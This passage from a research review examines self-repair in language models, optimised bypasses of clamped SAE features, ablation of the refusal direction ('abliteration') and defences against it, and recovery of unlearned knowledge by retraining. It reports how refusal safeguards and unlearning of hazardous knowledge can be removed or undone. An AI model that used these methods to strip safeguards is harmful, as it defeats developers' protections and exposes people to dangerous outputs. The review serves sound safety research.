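Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on a false one. On a dose scale where the true statement is at 1 and the false one at −1, the midpoint, 4, is a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2, which pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does, instead of just deleting its signal. If the two activations had been 4.5 and 3.5, setting the neuron to zero would have been a dose of −8. Replacing the activation with an average is gentler, but the dose still varies.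 For one name mover head in GPT-2 small, it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the sentence pairs.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later part contributed to the verdict at every dose. They gave the part the activation it would have had on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. The contribution $E$ is positive if the part supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, they found that it roughly follows a straight line:

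$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma$ is its response to the core. Parts with a negative slope are "counterweights" and parts with a positive slope are "relays". For one neuron in the Mistral model, the fitted values are −0.393 for "own" and −0.398 for $\gamma$:

| Dose | State of the core | Neuron's contribution |
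|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −0.79 |
| 0 | No signal | −0.39 |
| −1 | Opposite signal | about 0 |

If an ablation happened to correspond to dose 0, this neuron would still push the model away from the right verdict, but less than before. Its contribution would rise by 0.40, which could be mistaken for repair.

Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. In GPT-2 small, the same test covered the ten known heads in layers after two of the name movers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest counterweight was a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. Its slope was −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest.

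For the 68 that "followed the law", the slope was reliably different from zero, but the points did not have to lie close to a line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict two more. These predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better, and so did fitting a curve. The data favour a gradual response over a sudden change at some threshold, but they don't show that the response is linear.

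A component can have a negative slope even if it opposes nothing in the intact model. For example, a head with an "own" value of 0.4 and a $\gamma$ of −0.4 contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.4 when the signal disappears and 0.8 when the signal reverses. This head is a counterweight by the definition above, but most people would call it a backup. Some of the 52 are partly like this. One attention component in the Mistral model supported the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 without the core's signal.

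Gong and colleagues provide evidence that the GPT-2 backups are of this kind. They measure how much removing a head changes the output, before and after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by the increase. An opponent that merely weakened would get a negative score, because removing it would then change the output less. The documented backups ranked near the top. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, against 50% by chance. However, Ahmad and colleagues argue that zeroing the name movers can overshoot a dose of 0. If it did so here, an opponent might have switched from opposing to supporting.

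Gong and colleagues also tested whether any damage would activate the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 whose removal came closest to disturbing the output as much as removing the name movers did. With those heads removed, the method ranked the backups no better than chance. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tried to measure both effects at once. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in the Mary-and-John task. Changes later in the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Only about a third of this repair (0.32) came from heads known to suppress the predicted name, which now suppressed it less. All the other heads and feedforward layers contributed 0.51, and normalisation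 contributed the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 is a net figure that may include opposing neurons of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues describe, so it can't all count as new support.

The repair was weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family, which share the same training data, at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the margin. The model with 410 million parameters made up for the entire loss, while the one with 12 billion made up for about 0.12 of it. This is only one task, and the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model had restored far more on factual prompts, but the result is reason to doubt that repair in GPT-2 small is typical of current models.

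### What released opposition can restore

The two accounts of self-repair have different consequences for someone trying to suppress a behaviour. A backup is a remaining route if it carries the information by itself. Released opposition is not a route, since removing an objection to the right answer does not tell the model what the right answer is. Suppose that a head adds 3 to the margin for "Mary", a counterweight subtracts 2 and other parts add 1:

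| | Head | Counterweight | Other parts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Head removed, counterweight unchanged | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Head removed, counterweight released | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The release of the counterweight keeps the answer right only because the other parts still favour "Mary". If those parts contributed nothing, the margin would be 0 and the model would favour neither answer. A counterweight can therefore hide a weak remaining route until the main route is removed.

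Ahmad and colleagues state this more generally. Under their linear law, if an ablation sets the core to the same value for every statement, later parts can get information about truth only through other routes. Their experiments show that such routes existed. When they gave the core the value belonging to the opposite statement, which is more drastic than removing its signal, the models kept 43% to 47% of the original gap between true and false and, on average, still gave the right verdict.

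These experiments do not establish whether some parts contribute nothing until an ablation activates them. They also do not establish whether parts that normally counteract others explain why behaviour partly returns after developers train a model to unlearn something or interfere with its refusals.

### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours have something close to a bottleneck, at least on a narrow task. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model predicts that a person or a thing will come next. For example, a person should follow "The bridge was inspected by the", while something like a storm should follow "The bridge was flooded by the". They tested GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

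They ranked the connections between a model's parts by their estimated effect on this preference, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections (the "circuit") that could carry at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. The circuit included 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models, so the circuits were fairly spread out. Even so, disabling only the top 20 connections left at most 5.6% of the difference in any model. Disabling any other set of 20 that they tried left at least 58%.

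Punzo and colleagues then searched for backups by deleting connections and rerunning the search on what remained. After they deleted the top 20 connections, the best new circuit carried between 1.6% and 5.6% of the difference, depending on the model. When they deleted the full original circuit, the best new one never carried more than about 0.04%.

The repeated search could find little more, because disabling 20 connections had already nearly abolished the preference in an otherwise intact model. The first result is more informative because it means that no later part made up for the loss. The location of the connections may explain this. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the verb, and one of the most important connections carries the input into the first feedforward layer. Cutting a route so near its source may leave later parts without the information they need to compensate.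 The name movers, by contrast, sit late in GPT-2 small, where other heads can still copy the names from earlier positions.

Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over very many connections or that works only on other kinds of text. They also found that the circuits did not cover the whole concept. When they switched to a different set of sentences and asked for named people and things instead of common nouns, the full models still chose correctly 84% to 94% of the time, but the original circuits alone did so only 5% to 52% of the time. A developer who disabled the 20 connections would have blocked the preference for one sentence pattern, with no assurance that it was blocked for others.

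### Behaviour that returns while the features stay clamped

Removal tests show how a model responds to damage without outside help. Cui and colleagues ran a harder test, in which an optimiser searches for a way around the intervention. They clamped features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), holding chosen features at fixed values while the model ran. An SAE is a network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. A feature might respond to biology, for example, or to harmful requests.

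An SAE never reproduces a vector exactly. If $h$ is the original vector and $\hat h$ is the version rebuilt from the features, there is a remainder $e$, so that

$$h = \hat h + e.$$

When researchers clamp a feature, they usually change $\hat h$ and then add the same remainder $e$ back, as Cui and colleagues did. The clamp therefore leaves any information in $e$ unchanged.

The experiments used only cases in which the model had shown a behaviour and the clamp had suppressed it. With the clamp still on and the weights unchanged, an optimiser searched for a small change $\delta$ to the stream that would restore the behaviour without altering the clamped features. If the SAE computes such a feature from the stream's component along a direction $w$, this requires $w\cdot\delta = 0$, so that adding $\delta$ leaves the component unchanged. In the refusal test, the clamped features lay in several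 layers, and a change in one layer could alter features in the next, so the optimiser could satisfy the constraint only approximately.

| Test | What the clamp suppressed | Recovered under the constraint | Movement of the clamped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A separate classifier's detection of a category in the model's activations | 74.9% on average | 0.2% reactivated |
| Biology questions | Correct multiple-choice answers | 90 of 91 | None measured |
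| Name identification | A preference for the right name in GPT-2 small | 37 of 37 | 1.6% reactivated |
| Refusal | Answers to harmful requests | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 13.1% relative drift |

In the probe test, the categories came from short biographies and product reviews. Without the constraint, the optimiser restored detection in 81.9% of cases, so avoiding the clamped features lowered that rate by only about seven percentage points. The constraint also raised the share of cases in which the probe recovered and no clamped feature became active again, from 10% to 68%. This test shows only that a classifier can read the category again, not that the model would use it.

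The biology questions came from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, Cui and colleagues kept only questions the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four choices. Without the constraint, the optimiser restored all 91 suppressed answers but considerably disturbed the clamped features. It restored all but one of the answers with the constraint, and caused no measurable disturbance.

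Unlike in most safety failures, the model in the refusal test answered the harmful requests by default. The clamp made it refuse them, and the optimiser made it stop refusing again. Only 24 of 520 requests met the strict inclusion conditions, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 80% to 99%. On a second set of requests, the model stopped refusing in all 43 eligible cases.

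However, avoiding a refusal is a low standard, since a garbled or irrelevant reply also counts. The restored reply resembled the model's original answer in 15 of the 24 cases and 19 of the 43. The 13.1% drift is also not negligible, and most of it was clamped refusal features falling below the values the clamp had set.

Cui and colleagues split the change into three parts and added each back separately in the refusal test to see which was responsible for the result. Changes in the clamped features restored none of the 24 cases, so drift in those features alone cannot explain the result. Changes in all the other SAE features restored two. The part that the SAE could not express in features restored 23, as many as the complete change.

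Clamping more features did not stop the model from answering. In a related experiment with 20 features clamped, the model resumed answering instead of refusing in 42 of 45 cases. With 61 clamped, it did so in all 64 cases, but only eight of the replies resembled the original answers, so the wider clamp apparently damaged the replies.

### A route or a written-in answer?

Cui and colleagues conclude that the clamped features causally affect the behaviour but are not complete bottlenecks, because the behaviour can return through directions that the clamp leaves free. Their results show that the clamps left enough freedom in the residual stream to produce the behaviour. They don't show that the model has another route it would ever use, because the optimiser may have added the answer to the stream itself.

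In the biology test, the optimiser's objective was to raise the score of the correct choice. Identifying one of four choices takes two bits of information, which the optimiser got from the answer key. In terms of the data processing inequality, $\delta$ is a side channel. It could make the model choose the right letter even if the clamp had destroyed all the model's knowledge of the relevant biology. In that case, the answer would have returned through resupply from the answer key.

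A short calculation shows how little a success needs to prove. Let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the stream raises the desired score fastest, and let $P$ be the operation that deletes the forbidden directions from a vector. Moving by a small amount $\eta$ along $Pg$ raises the score by about

$$\eta\, g\cdot Pg = \eta\,\lVert Pg\rVert^2.$$

This is positive unless $g$ lies entirely within the forbidden directions. A stream vector in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so even clamping 100 features leaves at least 668 directions free. The optimiser can therefore almost always move the score in the desired direction, and the same calculation holds for the wrong name. If there is enough room for a large change, we should expect recovery whether or not a natural route exists.

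The size of the necessary change is thus more informative than the success rate. Cui and colleagues varied the maximum size of the change on six biology questions. The smallest changes restored none of the answers, a moderate one restored four, and a larger one restored all six. On the second set of harmful requests, the changes averaged about 5% of the size of the clamped state. These figures rule out wholesale replacement of the stream, but the paper does not compare them with the size of change needed to produce an arbitrary answer.

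The finding about the remainder also doesn't settle whether the change reopened an existing route or created a new one. An SAE learns to reconstruct the vectors that ordinary text produces. A change produced by an optimiser may look nothing like those vectors, in which case most of it would land in the remainder either way. Researchers have had a similar dispute about experiments that overwrite a few directions in the stream. Ahmad and colleagues note that some believe such edits can act through pathways that are dormant in normal use, while others contest this.

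Several controls would help show whether the 90 recoveries reflect surviving knowledge. The simplest is to optimise for a wrong answer under the same constraint and size limit. If the optimiser can make the model choose a wrong letter as easily as the right one, the recoveries are weak evidence of surviving knowledge. If the right answer consistently needs a much smaller change, the clamped model probably still favours it. Other controls could use questions about invented facts, whose answers no model can have learned, or a comparable model whose developers had kept the biology out of its training data.

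In a stronger control, the researchers would find one change that works across many biology questions, then apply it unchanged to questions the optimiser had never seen. If the answer choices appear in random order, a single fixed change cannot contain the right letters for new questions, so any improvement over the clamped model's score would have to come from knowledge the model still has. The name test could work the same way, with new names and the two roles balanced.

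In the refusal experiment, the distinction matters less for the refusal itself than for the content of the answer. "Do not refuse" contains very little information, while a detailed reply would normally have to draw on what the model has learned. But Cui and colleagues optimised $\delta$ partly to make the reply resemble the model's answer from before the clamp, so some of that answer may have entered through $\delta$. Repeating the optimisation without this part of the objective, and checking whether the replies are still coherent and relevant, would remove the ambiguity.

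Researchers could also test whether the unexplained remainder carries the behaviour when nobody is optimising anything. They would run the unclamped model, keep its SAE features unchanged and replace only the remainder with one from an unrelated prompt. If the behaviour weakened much more than after a random change of the same size, the remainder would be part of a route that the model already uses. If the behaviour did not change, the model could do without the remainder in normal use, although it might still rely on it once the features were clamped. Repeating the test with the clamp on would require a measure that the clamp only partly suppresses, such as a lowered answer score, because a behaviour that is already gone cannot weaken further.

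## Experiments that remove the refusal direction

The ablations described so far disabled part of a model to see whether an ability survived. In refusal ablation, researchers remove a safeguard, leaving intact the ability it was suppressing. This is an undone intervention, in which someone with access to the model's internals cancels the effect of the developer's refusal training.

### Finding and deleting the direction

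Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the residual stream vectors for each set. If $\mu_1$ is the average for harmful instructions and $\mu_0$ the average for harmless ones, the refusal direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

$$r = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1-\mu_0\rVert}.$$

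Deleting this direction from a vector $x$ gives

$$x' = x - r(r\cdot x).$$

The product $r\cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $r$, and the subtraction removes that part. Suppose vectors have two entries, and the averages are (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (1, 0), and the vector (6, 3) becomes (0, 3). The first entry of every vector becomes 0, so both averages become (0, 2). Belrose and colleagues' theorem on linear guardedness implies that no linear classifier can then separate the two sets at that point in the model.

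Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction at every layer and every token, so later layers could not restore it. An equivalent edit to the weights makes the change permanent. The researchers tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Without the direction, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

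Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tested three models on a different set of 550 harmful questions. Removing the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 100% to 20.7% in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from about 93% to 15.1% and 13.6% in two smaller Qwen models.

The models lost little general ability. Arditi and colleagues report that in the largest model of each family, the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, ranged from a drop of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.1. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

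The default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, could still make the Llama 2 models refuse after the deletion. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the edited 7-billion-parameter model complied 79.9% of the time without the system prompt and 22.6% of the time with it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. As with filters, whoever runs an open-weight model can also leave the system prompt out.

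### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and do not claim that their direction is the best or only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to search for others. They looked for "cones", sets of directions formed by adding a few perpendicular basis directions with non-negative weights. They wanted cones in which deleting any direction would make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless ones. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in small models.

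A cone doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. They defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that deleting either direction leave the other's strength in the stream unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this condition. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, deleting more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and deleting four or more produced more than deleting the standard direction did. Combining standard directions from different layers produced no similar increase.

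Independent directions can make refusal either more robust or more fragile. Suppose a model refuses when two independent signals add up to at least 1.0. If the signals for a blatantly harmful request are 1.2 and 1.1, either is enough for refusal, as in an OR gate, so the model still refuses after one is deleted. If the signals for a borderline request are 0.7 and 0.6, refusal requires both, as in an AND gate, and each additional required signal makes refusal more fragile because losing any one of them stops it. A mixture of the two cases would fit the Gemma results, where the model answered some requests after one direction was deleted and others only after several were.

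The search may also have exaggerated the number of mechanisms or missed some. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target replies, and produced the harmful ones by deleting the standard direction. To test whether inputs can affect one of the independent directions, they optimised strings of text to append to requests. The strings weakened the direction and produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as deleting it did. A prompt can therefore affect this direction, though optimised strings are not typical input.

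Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because a question lacks necessary information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. For instance, a direction based on requests for the impossible produced replies about what the model cannot do.

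Deleting the refusal directions revealed differences between them. On a shared test set, deleting the direction for a single category removed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma, at most 39% in Llama 3, and between 1% and 74% in Qwen. Deleting a single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70% to 87%, so the categories must share a large common component. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAE features: a small core was active across many categories, while many other features were specific to one or a few.

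Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to stop refusing requests on one subject and measured refusals on others. When they targeted general safety questions in a Mistral model, its refusal rate fell from 94% to 37% on those questions, from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity, and from 97% to 40% on bias. Refusal of toxic requests barely changed. Targeting cybersecurity had narrower effects, so refusals on different subjects seem to rely on partly shared mechanisms.

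### Refusal features that lie dormant

If a model has backup mechanisms for refusal, some may be undetectable until the main one is removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for these backups in a Gemma model and a Llama model. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of features whose removal would make the model answer. Together, the sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

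Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had marked them as critical. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of prompts that the models answered fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing an inactive feature should have no effect. They concluded that removing the active features had activated the inactive ones, which then restored the refusal. Removing the same number of random active features almost never produced a harmful answer.

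This is better evidence for dormant backups than most of the self-repair experiments, since a feature with zero activation was not opposing anything before the ablation. What the backups do is less clear. In Llama, 74% of them activated on formatting tokens, nearly all on the token that marks the start of the text. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector there cannot contain anything about the request that follows. A feature that activates there is responding to the ablation itself. It cannot be a second detector of harmful content, though it may still push the model towards refusal.

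### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, compared a model's vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. At the end of the instruction, the vectors grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, even when the model refused a harmless prompt or answered a harmful one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

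To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence on its own, because a refusal direction should also promote words like "No". The test with harmful requests is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally means that the request is harmless. The refusal direction seems to promote the language of refusal whatever the question is. When a reader raised this issue, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way.

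Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal signal of harmfulness. A developer could use that signal as a separate safeguard. In a test on requests disguised with persuasive language, a detector based on the signal inside a Qwen model was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) traced how models get from detecting a harmful request to refusing it. The study compared 18 models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Simple classifiers could already detect harmful requests from the models' activations before post-training, and generally did no better afterwards. In all 18 pairs, feedforward blocks raised the scores of refusal words on harmful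 requests more after post-training than before. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of this positive contribution before post-training and 64% afterwards.

The two stages are also connected. When Weng and colleagues altered earlier attention outputs, the refusal score changed, and resetting the later feedforward outputs to their original values removed much of that change. A process that depends on successive stages is easy to disrupt because disrupting any one of them is enough. This would explain why a model can stop refusing while its activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

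The angle between the harm and refusal directions depends on the model and on how researchers define them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds them nearly perpendicular at every layer of a multilingual model. *HARC* (2026) finds them closely aligned in the middle layers of a Llama and a Qwen model, and least aligned in the late layers. It proposes a fine-tuning method that makes the two signals move together, to make it harder for a prompt to suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal intact.

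### Defences that spread or hide refusal

Most chat models refuse with a short stock phrase at the start of the reply. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that this pattern concentrates refusal in one direction. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with longer replies. Each reply gave a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They also mixed in 5,711 ordinary prompts to preserve general ability. After this training, but before ablation, all three models refused every harmful test question. The training lowered their MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

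| Model after ablation | Refusals, original | Refusals, extended training | MMLU, original | MMLU, extended training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

In two of the models, ablation now lowered MMLU accuracy by about five points. That loss affects the person removing the safeguard, so a developer might welcome it. Some of the apparent refusals could be garbled text, because the judge only classified replies as safe or unsafe, and 10.9% of the ablated Llama model's replies were incoherent. Even if the judge had wrongly counted all of those as refusals, the model's refusal rate would still be about 82%.

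The reason for the improvement is less certain. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that ablation reduced the distance between the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts much more in the original models than in the retrained ones. But distance alone can't explain the refusals, because after ablation the averages in Llama 2 were 83 units apart in the original model and only 61 in the retrained one, which refused far more often. The comparison also lacks a model given the same amount of extra training with short refusals, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the longer format.

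Other defences try to make the direction harder to find. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to read them. The defence raised the refusal score after ablation by only 2.16 points in a Llama 3 model, which lost less than half a point on MMLU, and by 14.70 points in a Gemma 2 model, which lost more ability.

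Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead train the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction that an attacker would estimate. They measure separation as the squared gap between the two groups' averages along that direction, divided by the sum of the groups' variances. If both variances are 1, shrinking the gap from 4 to 1 reduces this measure from 8 to 0.5. Other terms in the training objective keep the model refusing harmful prompts and answering ordinary ones, so refusal has to rely on something other than that gap.

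Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models, using five attacks. Four of the attacks edit the weights to remove refusal. The table gives some of the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for how far the model complied with forbidden requests, and directness is the share of replies that address the question. ART and ReFAT train a model to keep refusing while the refusal direction is missing. AMRA is Truong's method.

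| Defence | Harm, standard ablation | Harm, worst of five attacks | Directness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

AMRA had the lowest harm scores in this group, largely because the model often failed to give a relevant answer to any kind of prompt. ART held up well against the standard ablation but much less well against the strongest attack, which shows how much the choice of attack matters.

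INSEP did best overall in a benchmark that its own developers designed. They ran the other defences at their published default settings and did not include extended-refusal training. They also did not test retraining, or attackers who optimise a new direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. The missing optimisation test matters because INSEP works by making the difference of averages a poor estimate of the refusal direction. Refusal in the defended model could still depend on a few directions that this estimate misses.

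### Is a safeguard easier to remove than a capability?

These experiments seem to show that a safeguard on one narrow route is easy to remove, while a capability spread over many routes is hard to remove. The claim about safeguards has good support, since deleting one direction in ordinary chat models removes most refusals and barely affects general knowledge.

Refusal has some redundancy. The three ablated models that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested still refused 14% to 21% of harmful questions, Llama 2 after ablation refused much more often with its system prompt than without it, and dormant features restored some refusals in both models that Prakash and colleagues studied. But deleting a single direction still removed most refusals. The redundancy also seems to be a by-product of training, since the models that strongly resist ablation are those whose developers trained for it. Refusal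 is thus narrow because of how developers have usually taught it, and they can change this to some extent.

Refusal ablation gives almost no support to the second half of the claim, because refusal training was not meant to remove the capability. Weng and colleagues found that post-training mainly strengthened a late step that turns signs of harm into refusal, which fits this view. Extended-refusal training even teaches the model to begin its refusal with an overview of the topic. The knowledge therefore remains when the refusal is removed, and it would remain even if it depended on a single fragile route. Some abilities do come close to depending on one route, such as the preference for people or things, which Punzo and colleagues nearly abolished by cutting 20 connections.

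Deciding whether to refuse takes far less information than answering, as in Cui and colleagues' experiments with clamped refusal features. A model can decline thousands of different requests with the same sentence, so one direction can control the decision.

The standard of success also differs. An attacker needs only one method that works, while a developer who wants to remove a capability has to block every method of recovering it. Refusal would look considerably more robust if an ablation counted as successful only when it eliminated refusals under every system prompt and in all 11 of Joad and colleagues' categories.

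A fairer test would damage refusal and capability in the same model by the same means and compare the losses. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) comes close to this with models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. With only one pass, one model kept 96% of its ability to detect harm, 40% of its task ability and 16% of its tendency to refuse. Refusal fell further than harm detection in all three models tested, but the evidence that it fell further than task ability was clear in only one.

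## Experiments that retrain a model after unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, whereas refusal training leaves it there. Researchers often test whether unlearning has worked by training the model a little further and seeing whether the answers come back.

### How developers make a model unlearn

Most methods need two collections of text, a forget set on the subject to remove and a retain set on subjects to keep.

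Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the training text a higher probability. Gradient ascent adjusts them the opposite way for the forget set. This can easily damage other abilities, so a common variant, gradient difference, trains normally on the retain set at the same time. It minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Each loss on the right measures how badly the model predicts the texts in its set, and $\alpha$ determines how much the retain set counts. Any change that worsens predictions on the forget set will satisfy the first term. The layers that retrieve a fact could therefore stay unchanged while a later layer learns to disrupt the answer.

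RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a model so that, in a few chosen layers, forget-set texts produce activations close to random vectors, while retain-set texts produce nearly the same activations as before. Later layers then receive noise for forget-set texts, but their weights may still store information about the subject.

Pruning sets the weights of selected neurons to zero, usually those that respond most strongly to the concept. This destroys the information in those weights, but neurons that respond more weakly may hold enough of the same information to take over their role after some retraining.

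### Revealed or taught again?

A model that answers correctly again after retraining may have kept the knowledge despite unlearning, or it may have learned the subject again from the new training. Many researchers therefore count the training steps or examples the model needs, assuming that it recovers old knowledge faster than it learns something new.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that this count has no reliable baseline. A comparable model that never had the knowledge could serve as one, but getting it usually means training a second large language model from scratch. A developer can also raise the count by making the model harder to train, without removing any knowledge.

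They define removal through mutual information. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

In other words, if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

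1. They collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another. One collection pairs major events of the 20th century with their years.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts.
3. They divide the facts into five groups of 157 and retrain the model on four of the groups.
4. They test it on the fifth.

If the facts are independent, training on four groups cannot teach the model the answers in the fifth. A rise in accuracy on the fifth group therefore means that the answers were still in the weights, and that training undid whatever was stopping the model from giving answers of this kind. The control suggested earlier for the clamped biology questions uses the same reasoning, since a single change fitted to some questions has to work on others.

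### What the split-facts test found

Deeb and Roger mainly used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They tested unlearning by gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the test did not depend on the format used for unlearning.

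They measured success by the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on facts the model had learned in pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. This held for the event dates, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects.

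The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model would have regained 27.8 of the original 35 points above chance, or 79%. Deeb and Roger also reported the best result from several training settings, which raises the figures slightly. Neither effect changes the conclusion that most of the information had survived.

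Strengthening RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25% did not stop the model from scoring well on the event dates after retraining. RepNoise is a defence that adds noise to a model's harmful representations to resist fine-tuning. After a wider search over training settings, the model defended with RepNoise did as well as the original.

Two checks make the test more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. The first half must therefore still have contained the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. In the second check, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining.

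A failure to recover anything would be weaker evidence than a success. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining the model on four groups of facts might not recover the fifth. The test also works only for separate facts. Skills such as programming are hard to divide into independent pieces, and many of the capabilities that worry developers are skills of this kind.

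### Facts added by fine-tuning

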